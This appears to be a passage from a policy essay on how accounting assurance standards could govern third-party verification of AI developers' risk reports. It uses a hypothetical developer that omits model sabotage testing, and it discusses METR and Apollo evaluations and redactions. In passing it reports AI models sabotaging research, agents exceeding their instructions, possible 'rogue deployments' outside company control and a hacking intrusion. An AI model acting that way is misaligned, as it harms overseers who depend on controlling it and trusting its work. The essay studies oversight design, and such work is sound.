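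*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A developer with a threshold of twice the earlier rate could adopt the cautious rule and treat the threshold as reached. But the interval partly reflects how METR weighed the evidence, and another team might weigh it differently. Outsiders would struggle to check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An accounting firm could ask to see that evidence, but seeing it would not establish which interpretation was right.

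Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. A computer can check whether a program works, but a research idea's score depends on who marks it. Criteria could specify a marking guide and a panel, though a different panel might still disagree.

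Results also depend heavily on where the data come from. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Two practitioners using different data could therefore reach very different results without either making a mistake.

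### Whether poor measures excuse the omission

Larkfield could argue that it should not have to cover sabotage until someone develops a consistent test for it. It would be odd for ISAE 3000 to require a developer to use criteria that the standard forbids the practitioner to accept.

The same lack of a test can support the opposite conclusion. If sabotage cannot be measured consistently, no claim that depends on sabotage being unlikely has suitable criteria. Nobody could then properly attest that a model "poses no severe risk", however good the tests for other threats were. Showing that its competitors had no test either would not help Larkfield.

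Both arguments are right, but about different claims. Under A36, the lack of a test for a threat can excuse leaving that threat out of a narrow claim, but it rules out the broad claim.

Larkfield's best remaining argument is that criteria need only produce "reasonably" consistent results, which leaves room for some disagreement. But METR and Anthropic are about as competent as anyone to assess automated research, and even they were unsure how to interpret the evidence. The argument is stronger for cyberattacks, where a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded.

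AISI's position was close to the stricter reading. It judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe, but thought outsiders could still usefully verify developers' claims about capabilities and safety. AISI wrote this before it changed its name in February 2025, and models and tests have changed a great deal since, so the statement is weak evidence of its current view. The later guide from the International Network, to which the UK belongs, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. This is consistent with AISI's earlier view, though excluding a topic from one guide is not a judgment about certification.

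### Declining, narrowing or checking the process

If Larkfield insists on the broad claim, the firm has to decline the whole engagement unless the law requires it to accept. If Larkfield will drop the claim, the firm has two other options.

The firm could attest only to the threats that Larkfield can measure consistently, and explain next to its conclusion why sabotage is missing. This is honest, but over several years assurance could keep improving on the easier threats while the most serious ones get none. The International Network warns of a similar effect within testing, where a decision to automate can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. The firm should therefore ask at each new engagement whether the reason for leaving out sabotage still holds. OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their permitted scope, for example, would make it harder for a developer to claim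 that it had no way to test any part of autonomous action.

The firm could also replace the capability criterion with a process criterion. Larkfield would then claim that it had assessed the threat by a stated method, rather than that the model is unlikely to sabotage its research. Two firms could check this claim and get the same answer, because they would only need to compare Larkfield's records with the method. Brundage and colleagues make process checks a large part of their proposal, in which auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and the best practice in the industry.

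A process criterion can be almost empty, however. If the stated method was for three senior staff to discuss sabotage for an hour, Larkfield could meet it in an afternoon. A more useful criterion would require Larkfield to:

- test the most capable model it uses internally, with the tools that model normally has;
- spend a minimum amount of effort on drawing out the model's abilities;
- record every run, including any that staff discarded, and the reasons;
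- have people outside the product team judge the results;
- state in advance what findings would change its conclusion.

An accountant could check most of these with some specialist help. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors define the metrics and criteria themselves, which would make it harder for a developer to choose an easy method.

Even a demanding process can end in a poorly supported conclusion. Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research, but when METR reviewed its report in May 2026, METR found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. A firm that attested only that Anthropic had carried out the assessment could have been correct and still missed the main problem.

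Whether a process criterion meets users' needs depends on the decision they are making. A regulator checking whether Larkfield followed its own safety policy would get what it needed. An insurer could use the report to judge whether Larkfield had been careless. But a hospital deciding whether to let the model control its systems needs to know what the model is likely to do, which a report on Larkfield's method does not cover. If Larkfield presented that report to the hospital as assurance about sabotage, the criteria would probably be unsuitable under A50 because the result would mislead an intended user.

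Process evidence is more useful when it supports a measurement. In its work on GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Larkfield could use process evidence the same way for its biological and cyber tests. For sabotage, it could offer a separate process claim with its own conclusion, as long as it said plainly that nobody had measured the risk itself.

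## What follows a refusal

Suppose Larkfield still claims that its model poses no severe risk and still won't test for sabotage, and the accounting firm has judged the criteria incomplete. Under paragraph 25 of ISAE 3000, the firm must first discuss the problem with the party hiring it, here Larkfield. It declines only if Larkfield won't fix the problem and no law requires the firm to accept the engagement.

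The discussion may do more good than the refusal, because Larkfield hears the objection before it has promised customers a report, when it can still reword a claim or plan different tests fairly cheaply. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because the changes are made in private and the revised plan looks like any other.

The legal exception would matter if a statute required a particular audit firm to report on every frontier developer. The firm would have to accept the Larkfield engagement, but the IAASB considers such engagements outside its standards, so the firm's report could not mention ISAE 3000. A specialist might notice the missing reference, but a hospital manager probably wouldn't. A legislature that requires verifiers to accept engagements should therefore also require them to state why they would otherwise have declined.

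A firm that refuses can only withhold its report, because ISAE 3000 gives it no power to order a sabotage test or delay a release. Larkfield could start selling the model the next day with its own unverified risk report. The refusal hurts Larkfield only if a customer, insurer or regulator insists on assurance.

### A gap discovered after acceptance

Suppose the summary the firm saw before signing listed a sabotage test, but the full plan showed that the "test" was an hour's discussion among staff. Paragraph 42 requires the firm to raise the matter with Larkfield, then decide whether the two can resolve it, whether to continue, and whether and how to tell readers.

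Under paragraph 43, a firm that finds the criteria unsuitable must consider withdrawing, if the law allows. If it stays, it can reach one of three conclusions.

- A qualified conclusion suits a small defect, such as a vague scoring rule in one biological test. It suits Larkfield's case badly, because an exception for sabotage would cover one of the main ways in which "no severe risk" could be false.
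- In an adverse conclusion, the firm would tell readers that the report is materially wrong. This fits if "no severe risk" would mislead them.
- A disclaimer fits if the firm cannot tell whether the claim is sound.

Paragraph 43 expressly allows an adverse conclusion when the criteria themselves are unsuitable. The verifier could cite it if Larkfield's lawyers argued that an adverse conclusion requires a misstatement, that a misstatement is a departure from the criteria, and that Larkfield applied its criteria faithfully.

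The firm may prefer to withdraw, but that could leave users worse off. An adverse report would describe the gap, while ISAE 3000 doesn't require anyone to announce a withdrawal. The report would only help users who received it, though, and Larkfield could choose not to publish it. The firm should settle who will receive its report before it starts work.

What a firm can do about unsuitable criteria depends, perhaps more than it should, on when it discovers the problem. If it does so before accepting the engagement, it has to decline, because ISAE 3000 does not let a firm knowingly accept unsuitable criteria in order to criticise them. A firm that discovers the problem after accepting may continue and issue an adverse report.

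### The developer's remaining options

Larkfield has at least seven ways to respond to a refusal. Only one of them commits it to testing for sabotage.

| Larkfield's next step | What its customers get | Does anyone test for sabotage? |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the testing scope | Assurance on the broad claim, if the new criteria are suitable | Yes |
| Narrow the claim | Assurance on the biological and cyber results | No |
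| Restrict the report to named users | Assurance for users who don't need to know about sabotage | No |
| Buy agreed-upon procedures | Factual findings without an opinion | Only if the agreed steps include it |
| Buy consulting | Usually nothing, since the advice is for Larkfield | Only if Larkfield wants it |
| Hire another verifier | Assurance from a firm that did not object | No |
| Publish without a verifier | Larkfield's own report | No |

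Restricting the report to named users can fix the defect because it changes who the intended users are. An insurer that covers only losses from biological misuse could reasonably rely on criteria that leave out sabotage. But a restriction doesn't help if the named user needs the missing information. A hospital, for example, would need it even if it were the report's only reader.

Restrictions are also hard to enforce. A notice on the cover won't stop Larkfield's sales staff from quoting the report to everyone else, so the firm would want a contract that controls how Larkfield quotes the report and lets the firm publicly correct misleading statements.

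Consulting might do more for safety than any other option except a wider scope. A consultant could help Larkfield build its first sabotage test without being bound by the rules on suitable criteria. The IAASB describes consulting as work whose scope the parties agree on, generally for the client's benefit alone.

Larkfield can't avoid those rules by calling the work consulting, however, because any service that meets the definition of an assurance engagement counts as one. If the consultant writes a conclusion meant to raise customers' confidence in Larkfield's report, the preconditions still apply. ISAE 3000 makes a narrow exception for opinions that are incidental to other work, but only if the report is solely for the users it names, those users have agreed in writing that the work is not meant as assurance, and the report does not present it as assurance. A consultant's letter on Larkfield's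 public website would not qualify.

### Agreed-upon procedures

Larkfield could instead ask the firm to run 200 listed cyber tasks on version 3 of the model and compare the scores with those in its risk report. The firm might report that the scores differed on 14 tasks, but it would not say whether 200 tasks were enough or whether the model was safe.

The PCAOB's *AT Section 201, Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* sets older US conditions for such work. The practitioner must agree on the procedures with the "specified parties", meaning the client and the users who will receive the report. Those parties must take responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient for their purposes. The practitioner ordinarily gets each party's agreement directly. The procedures must be likely to produce reasonably consistent findings, and only the specified parties may use the report.

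These conditions make users, rather than the practitioner, responsible for spotting a missing threat. The parties may agree on procedures as limited as they like, and the practitioner does not have to work out what an ordinary attestation engagement would have added. The users bear the risk that the procedures are insufficient. A large bank with its own AI security team might be good at spotting omissions, but a small hospital might sign without realising that it could have asked for a sabotage test.

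The PCAOB text keeps the suitability test, but the test has much less effect there because the criteria must be complete only for the specific subject of the procedures. If that subject is the scores on 200 cyber tasks, leaving out sabotage does not make the criteria incomplete.

Other conditions protect users better. The practitioner should report every finding, so Larkfield could not ask it to drop an embarrassing one. The practitioner also should not agree to overly subjective procedures. "Check that the sabotage risk is low" would be too subjective, because two practitioners could do very different things and both claim to have checked. The practitioner may not just read Larkfield's report and repeat its contents, and it may not add that nothing suspicious came to its attention.

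The current standards rely more on the client. Under ISRS 4400 (Revised), the IAASB's standard for this work, the client must acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate for the purpose of the engagement. The practitioner must expect to get the necessary information and be able to describe the procedures and findings objectively, in terms that are clear and not misleading. AT-C 215, the AICPA's equivalent, also requires the client's acknowledgment. A revision that took effect in 2021 removed the requirement that users take responsibility for the sufficiency of the procedures, and it allowed reports for general use. Larkfield could therefore acknowledge that its own procedures are appropriate and publish the findings.

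ISRS 4400 (Revised) still gives the firm one ground for refusing a narrow plan. A practitioner must decline if it knows of facts suggesting that the procedures are inappropriate for the engagement's purpose. Procedures covering only biological and cyber tests are inappropriate if Larkfield wants to convince hospitals that the model can safely run unattended, but they may be fine if it only wants to show that its published scores match its records. The firm should therefore get the purpose in writing and compare it with how Larkfield plans to use the report.

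### Proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency companies have shown how a weak engagement can reassure people about the wrong thing. Customers of an exchange want to know that they can withdraw the digital assets it holds for them. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, several companies offered "proof of reserves", in which an outsider typically confirmed that a company held certain assets at one moment.

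Suppose an exchange holds assets worth $5 billion and owes its customers $6 billion. A proof-of-reserve report could correctly confirm the $5 billion even though the exchange is $1 billion short. The PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) warned that the procedures behind these reports probably did not cover what a company owed or whether it had borrowed the assets. An exchange could borrow $1 billion before the count and return it afterwards, and customers would not learn this from the report.

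Accurate results on biological and cyber misuse don't show that Larkfield's model is safe when the tests leave out sabotage, just as an accurate count of an exchange's assets doesn't show that it can pay its customers when the count leaves out its debts. The results could also soon be out of date, since a firm could confirm the scores for version 3 a week before Larkfield released version 4. The AI omission may be harder to notice than the exchange's, because any accountant knows that solvency depends on debts as well as assets, but there is no equally settled list of the threats that "no severe risk" should cover.

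Under the agreed-upon procedures, the crypto company's management chose the steps, and the report did not claim that they were sufficient. Other reports purported to give limited or reasonable assurance, but no uniform standards applied, so the results depended partly on which standard the company and its provider had selected. The PCAOB advisory concluded that none of these reports gave the public meaningful assurance. The advisory gives the views of the staff of the regulator's investor advocate and is not a rule.

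The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned investors that lesser services with names such as "GAAP audit" or "Valuation Audit" were no substitute for audits by registered firms under PCAOB standards. Larkfield could cause similar confusion by putting "independently verified" above a list of agreed-upon findings.

The PCAOB staff describe companies trying to calm their customers, not companies that auditors had turned away, so the episode is better evidence about weak reports than about refusals. Verifiers' withdrawal from crypto is closer to a refusal. The accounting group Mazars halted its work with crypto firms worldwide, according to Inside Public Accounting. After its outside partner stopped serving the industry, the exchange Binance came to rely solely on self-verification, according to Blockworks' *Crypto ‘Proof of Reserves’ Don’t Prove Solvency*, so customers lost a weak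 outside report and did not get a better one.

### Shopping for a verifier

Larkfield could also take the same plan to other firms. If it approaches five, and each independently refuses with a probability of 0.8, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore about 67%.

| Chance that each verifier refuses | Chance that at least one of five accepts | Chance that at least one of ten accepts |
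|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% |

Each of five firms would have to refuse about 98% of the time to keep the chance that at least one accepts down to 10%. Firms are unlikely to be that consistent while the suitability test leaves so much to professional judgment.

The calculation assumes that the firms decide independently. If all five used the same public list of threats and always reached the same answer, Larkfield's chance would stay at 20% however many firms it approached. But Larkfield might learn from each refusal which phrases to avoid. The fifth firm could then see a plan that sounded better than the original but tested nothing more.

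Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly, which by itself would make shopping easier. If Larkfield could approach ten firms instead of five, each would need to refuse about 89% of the time, rather than 80%, to keep the chance that at least one accepts at 67%. Brundage and colleagues would pair this growth with accreditation and a body that could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation. How well that worked would depend mostly on the most lenient accredited firm.

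If reports became mandatory, Larkfield could no longer release its model without one. A refusal would harm it more, but it would also have more reason to look for a lenient verifier. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the verifier.

Liability could make verifiers look harder at what the plan left out, since they might have to compensate a hospital. Some might respond by offering only agreed-upon procedures, particularly under rules like the older US ones, which make users bear the risk that the procedures are insufficient.

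Disclosing refusals would help more directly. If Larkfield had to tell the fifth firm that four others had declined, and why, the fifth would at least know which questions to ask. US securities rules require listed companies to announce an auditor's resignation, but not a firm's refusal to take the work in the first place. The duty to disclose would probably have to fall on the developer, because accountants owe their clients confidentiality. But publishing every refusal could backfire if developers then approached only the firms they expected to accept.

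Accounting firms also face professional discipline. ISAE 3000 requires them to keep a file that would let an experienced outsider understand their significant judgments. A disciplinary body with authority over the work could use that file to ask why one firm accepted a plan that four others had refused. However, the PCAOB had no authority over proof-of-reserves reports, and a verifier outside the accounting profession may not hold a licence that could be revoked.

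### Accepting limits and disclosing them

A verifier outside the accountancy rules can accept a flawed engagement and publish the flaws. METR did something close to this in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's report on automated research. It found that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing. If METR had refused to review the report because the survey was weak, the public would not have seen this criticism.

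METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a harder case. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

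Anthropic had said in October that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power or training, was commercially sensitive. It said it would therefore give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. For the November assessment, it said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

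A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, responded in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, dated December 4. White declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, so even a parliamentary committee had to take METR's reading of the evidence largely on trust. White accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

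An accounting firm might not have had to refuse on these terms. ISAE 3000 addresses limits on the evidence the practitioner can obtain, and METR had seen the material that Anthropic later removed. Accountants don't normally publish their working papers either, but their readers can get some confidence from common methods, a required engagement file and the threat of discipline. METR's readers have less of this to rely on.

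The missing evidence matters more because the study of how people could lose control of AI is still young. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop in a field this young if people have to rely on opaque judgment. When experts agree on how to measure something, a reader can accept a short conclusion from a competent verifier. But METR and Anthropic were themselves unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so other researchers might have reached a different conclusion from it.

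The November assessment was still more useful to the public than a refusal would have been. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and judged that the use of AI in research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. A verifier that insisted on publishing all its evidence might have been unable to tell the public any of this.

Accepting limited terms may also lead to better ones. For its report earlier in the year on four companies' internal agents, METR had more direct access and more editorial independence than in previous engagements. It concluded that those agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running outside their company's control. The companies are unlikely to have welcomed that finding. However, an evaluator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

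None of this justifies accepting Larkfield's broad claim. Anthropic redacted evidence that METR had examined, whereas nobody has test results on sabotage at Larkfield. A verifier could disclose that this evidence did not exist, but could not give readers an expert's judgment of it.

Apollo Research has negotiated terms that cover missing evidence in more detail. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of a four-month assessment inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo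 may disclose that and explain how it limits the findings.

Readers can then draw their own conclusions from OpenAI's silence. A verifier could go further and make an adverse inference, treating an unjustified denial of access as a sign that the hidden evidence is unfavorable. ISAE 3000 mostly does not go this far. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, while an adverse conclusion normally requires a material misstatement. However, if the client refuses to provide a requested written statement, the practitioner must reconsider the client's integrity and how far to trust its other evidence.

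How much a developer's refusal to share logs reveals depends on how often developers with clean logs would also refuse. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that Larkfield's internal logs show serious sabotage. If developers with bad logs withhold them 90% of the time and developers with clean logs do so 30% of the time, a refusal raises the verifier's estimate to about 43%. If developers with clean logs withhold them 80% of the time, because all developers guard their secrets, the estimate rises only to about 22%.

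The verifier can learn more from a denial by removing the innocent reasons for it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If Larkfield also turned down that offer, confidentiality would be a much weaker explanation for the denial.

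## How climate and sustainability standards treat exclusions

A company that reports its greenhouse gas emissions can mislead people in much the same way as Larkfield, by measuring some sources accurately and leaving out the rest. ISAE 3410, the IAASB's standard for assurance on greenhouse gas statements, has a rule for this that practitioners must apply before they accept the work, in addition to the preconditions in ISAE 3000.

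Under paragraph 17(a), the practitioner in charge must determine that both the statement and the engagement have "sufficient scope to be useful to intended users". This wording comes from the edition that New Zealand's External Reporting Board publishes, the XRB's *Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012). The AUASB, which sets Australia's auditing standards, uses the same words. The practitioner must consider in particular:

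- whether it is reasonable for the statement to leave out significant emissions that the company has quantified or could readily quantify;
- whether it is reasonable for the engagement to leave out significant emissions that the company does report.

A similar rule for AI would apply to Larkfield both when it left sabotage out of its report and when it reported on four threats but asked for assurance on only two. ISAE 3000 has no such rule, so a practitioner has to rely on the definition of completeness and the suggestions in paragraphs A44 and A56.

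The rule covers emissions that a company *could* readily quantify, so a company can't escape it by choosing not to measure them. This would help with a developer that never tested for sabotage, a case the example in A44 doesn't quite fit.

Paragraph 17(b) requires the criteria to cover, at a minimum, how the company decides which operations to include, which gases it counts, how it may quantify them, and what it must disclose so that users understand its main judgments. The list of gases is therefore part of the criteria, which weakens any argument by Larkfield's lawyers that a list of threats only defines the subject matter.

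### A company that reports a tenth of its emissions

Suppose a cement maker's kilns emit 900 units of greenhouse gas a year, and generating the electricity it buys emits another 100. The company keeps good fuel and production records, so it could readily quantify the kiln emissions, but its statement covers only the emissions from electricity.

The statement covers only emissions from electricity, which make up 100 of the company's 1,000 units. In this example, the practitioner would treat an error of 5 units in the statement as material. The 900 units omitted are 180 times that amount, but omitting them isn't an error if the criteria cover only electricity. The next year, electricity emissions fall to 80 units and kiln emissions rise to 960. The statement shows a 20% cut, although total emissions have risen by 4%, to 1,040 units. A practitioner could confirm every published figure and still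 help to mislead readers about the company's emissions.

A cement maker's kiln emissions are Scope 1, because they come from sources the company owns or controls, and its electricity emissions are Scope 2. Under ISAE 3410, an exclusion may be unreasonable if, for example, a company has significant Scope 1 emissions but reports only Scope 2. The cement maker would therefore need a good reason to leave out the kilns.

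| Reason for omitting the 900 units | Would it justify the omission? |
|---|---|
| The only user is a regulator that asked about electricity alone | Probably, if nobody else will rely on the statement |
| The same users already have a separate, reliable statement on the kilns | Possibly, if the new statement refers them to it |
| The kilns fall outside the boundary the company has drawn around its operations | Not if the boundary is likely to mislead users |
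| The kilns are hard to measure | No, because the company could readily quantify their emissions |
| The kiln figures would look bad | No |

ISAE 3410 says more about bad reasons for an exclusion than good ones. The reason involving a regulator relies on the standard's guidance that criteria for a regulator's special purpose may suit only that regulator. The reason involving a separate statement is an inference from the requirement that the statement be useful. The company also could not include the kilns at first and then ask to drop them to avoid a likely qualified conclusion. The XRB text gives this as an example of a change that may lack a reasonable justification.

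Now suppose the cement maker reports all 1,000 units but asks for assurance only on the 100 from electricity. Readers can see the total, but the exclusion may still be unreasonable because the assurance would cover only a small proportion of the reported emissions.

The answer is less clear if the missing 900 units are Scope 3, which covers all other indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and business travel. A consulting firm, for example, might emit 100 units through its offices and 900 through flights and purchases. Under A31, reporting Scope 3 is usually optional because almost no company could quantify all of it. But A31 also says that Scope 3 emissions can be much larger than the rest, especially for service companies, and that a practitioner may then consider it inappropriate to accept an engagement that leaves out significant Scope 3 emissions.

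Some of these emissions are also hard to measure consistently. For air travel, different methods can give widely varying figures from the same data. Under A34, it may be appropriate to leave such emissions out of the *engagement*. The consulting firm could then publish an estimate and explain the uncertainty, and the practitioner could report on the rest. Larkfield could similarly describe what it knows about sabotage and say clearly that nobody has given assurance on that information. It would still have to drop its claim of "no severe risk".

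The practitioner must keep looking for gaps after accepting the engagement. In both limited and reasonable assurance engagements, the practitioner must consider how likely the company is to have omitted a potentially significant emission.

### Choosing topics for a sustainability report

Sustainability reports also cover subjects such as water, safety at work and human rights, which have no common unit. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised) to Sustainability* (2021), the source of the earlier mining example, therefore relies more on users' needs and the company's reasons. The IAASB considers it generally inappropriate to select for assurance only the parts of a report that are easier to assure or that make the company look good.

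In one IAASB example, a water utility has had complaints about its drinking water, and a regulator is investigating how it treats wastewater. The utility asks for assurance on those two subjects alone, and the IAASB accepts that this narrow scope may have a rational purpose. The utility has chosen the subjects that readers are most likely to worry about.

In the other, a company starts a water-saving programme at sites A and B and gets assurance on the results, while site C has yet to begin. A year later, A and C have cut their water use, but B is using more than before the programme. The company proposes to leave B out of the assurance while it investigates. The IAASB thinks an engagement that excludes B is unlikely to have a rational purpose, even if the company discloses why it left B out. Under that approach, a developer that got alarming sabotage results could not justify excluding them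 by disclosing that it was still investigating.

In a third example, the omission is in the report itself. A maker of mobile network equipment asks for assurance on its whole sustainability report. The report does not mention that the company's newest masts are under investigation over serious concerns about human health, or that it has stopped installing them. The IAASB concludes that criteria that do not require the company to report such information are unlikely to be complete, even if they come from a recognised framework. Similarly, if Larkfield knew that its model had interfered with experiments, it could not justify not reporting this by citing an industry framework that left out sabotage.

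The guidance also contains a more direct answer to Larkfield's lawyers than the mining example. Under the guidance, criteria establish what a company reports, including its topics, as well as how it measures them. If a framework does not identify the topics in enough detail, the company will ordinarily need a process for choosing them.

However, the guidance gives the lawyers a partial defence. When an engagement covers only part of a report, the practitioner judges completeness in relation to that part. A developer that asks for assurance only on its cyber results can therefore have complete criteria, and the practitioner has to rely on the rational purpose requirement to object to the selection.

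Some companies rotate assurance, covering each topic once every few years. The IAASB accepts that this might suit a company's sponsorship of educational events. It is much more doubtful about rotating assurance of water use at a drinks company that uses a lot of water in a dry region, because users will want that information all the time. Rotation would work poorly for AI threats, since a developer that covered biology this year and sabotage the next might have replaced the model in between.

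### What ISSA 5000 changes

The IAASB has since written a standard for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), it takes effect for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, or for information as at a specific date on or after that day. Practitioners may adopt it earlier; otherwise, for a company whose year starts in January, the first full year it covers will be 2027.

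ISSA 5000 will replace ISAE 3410. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Basis for Conclusions* (2024) explains that many commenters on the draft could not tell when each standard would apply. The board decided to use ISSA 5000 for all sustainability information, including emissions, and to propose withdrawing ISAE 3410 once the new standard took effect. In January 2025, the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) gave the same date for the withdrawal, and the board expected to finish the formal process that year. A practitioner checking emissions for calendar year 2026 would probably still use ISAE 3410 unless it had adopted ISSA 5000 early.

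The new standard, ISSA 5000, is stricter than ISAE 3000 about partial assurance. Under paragraph 80, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the practitioner must determine whether the engagement as a whole will be useful and not misleading. If the scope excludes part of the report, the practitioner must also determine whether that scope is appropriate. ISAE 3000 lists similar points only as matters the practitioner may consider.

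Explanatory paragraph A216 lists exclusions that may make the scope inappropriate. They include information that may be significant to users' decisions, information the company could readily measure and whose absence may mislead, and bad news when good news is in scope. Any one of these may be enough, so a practitioner could object to an important gap without suspecting the company of hiding anything. But companies may have legitimate reasons for a narrow scope, particularly when they report voluntarily or are still developing their methods for some topics.

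A217 suggests considering the information a company uses in its own decisions, because users may well be interested in it too. If managers at an AI developer like Larkfield read reports of the model's misbehaviour before deciding how much access to give it inside the company, they would struggle to argue that a hospital doesn't need to know about such behaviour.

Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner must also consider whether the company has a process for choosing what to report. The IAASB debated exempting narrow engagements but decided against it because the amount of work can vary with the engagement. Under the IAASB guide, the practitioner may consider declining if there is no process. A company doesn't need a process if the criteria already specify the topics and the framework doesn't require one. Anthropic requires its risk reports to explain how it chose the risks to assess,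 which would give a practitioner something to examine, though a developer can follow a careful process and still leave out a major threat.

The guide is more direct than the standard about narrow scopes. It says an engagement has no rational purpose if its scope excludes the topics most relevant to users, and that assessing this is particularly important when a client asks for a very narrow engagement or changes the scope from year to year. The guide is not binding, but a firm that accepted a scope without those topics would have trouble explaining why it ignored the advice.

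ISSA 5000 is less explicit than ISAE 3410, however, about information that a company leaves out of its report altogether. Its rule on scope, paragraph 80(c), deals with information that the company reports but excludes from the assurance. It has no direct equivalent of ISAE 3410's question about emissions that a company could readily quantify but leaves out of its statement. For the cement maker's kilns, a practitioner would have to rely on the completeness of the criteria, the company's process for choosing topics, and the requirement that the engagement not mislead. The IAASB concluded that ISSA 5000 adequately covers the requirements of ISAE 3410. A careful practitioner would probably reach the same answer under either standard, although the omission is easier to overlook under ISSA 5000.

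### Whether practitioners refuse

ISSA 5000 keeps the duty to decline that ISAE 3000 imposes. The implementation guide explains this duty but gives no figures on how often practitioners decline, and neither does the South African evidence described earlier. The guide's example of a missing precondition involves a public-sector practitioner whom the law requires to accept the engagement anyway.

Refusals would be hard to count, because a practitioner who doubts that a company is ready can offer a separate "readiness assessment", which identifies what the company must fix before it can get assurance. The company might then improve its report, or drop the idea of assurance, without anyone recording a refusal. So the climate and sustainability standards are good evidence that accountants can write a rule against misleading exclusions, but not of how often practitioners enforce it.

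### A model rule for AI threats

An equivalent rule for AI could read:

> Before accepting an engagement on an AI risk report, the practitioner shall determine that both the report and the engagement cover enough threats to be useful to the intended users. If the report omits a threat that could reasonably affect those users' decisions, and that the developer has assessed or could readily assess, the practitioner shall determine whether the omission is reasonable. The practitioner shall do the same if the engagement excludes such a threat from assurance.

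This rule borrows the question about omissions from ISAE 3410, because a developer that never mentions sabotage has no statement about it to exclude from assurance. The rule should supplement the suitability test, not replace it. Otherwise a developer could claim "no severe risk" while arguing that it couldn't readily assess sabotage. The word "readily" would also cause disputes, since a start-up may be unable to afford a $1 million test that one of the largest developers could easily afford.

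The analogy with emissions is weakest when judging which omissions are significant. Companies can convert different greenhouse gases into a common unit, carbon dioxide equivalent, and add them up, which is how a practitioner knows that the cement maker left out 90% of its emissions. AI threats have no such unit. A practitioner could compare them by expected deaths, but the result would depend heavily on whose estimates the practitioner used.

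Suppose experts agree that a model's biological risk amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. For sabotage, one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Another puts it at 1 in a million, or one expected death. Sabotage makes up about 91% of the combined risk on the higher estimate and about 9% on the lower one. A rule that required developers to cover, say, 80% of the total risk would be useless if experts disagreed this much.

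AI threats may also combine in ways that emissions do not. Emissions from the kilns and the electricity add up to 1,000 units whether or not the same company is responsible for both. But an AI agent that is both good at hacking and willing to exceed its instructions can be far more dangerous than one with only one of these traits, as the intrusion into Hugging Face suggested. A practitioner who judged each omission separately could miss this combined danger.

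The claims also differ, because a greenhouse gas statement reports how much a company emitted, not how much damage the emissions will do. The IAASB guide notes that a company's emissions are generally identifiable, but that its effect on global temperature might not be, because that effect is hard to separate from those of other causes. Larkfield's cyber scores are more like an emissions figure, while "no severe risk" is more like a claim about the effect on temperature.

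These differences weaken the comparison with ISAE 3410 more than the comparison with ISSA 5000, which already applies to topics without a common unit. A practitioner cannot convert workplace injuries into litres of polluted water, but can still ask whether leaving out either would affect a reader's decision. The model rule uses the same test, so it could also work without a common unit. It would require more judgment than a percentage would, at least until a law or code specified which threats a report must cover.

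## What happened in platform audits and privacy assessments

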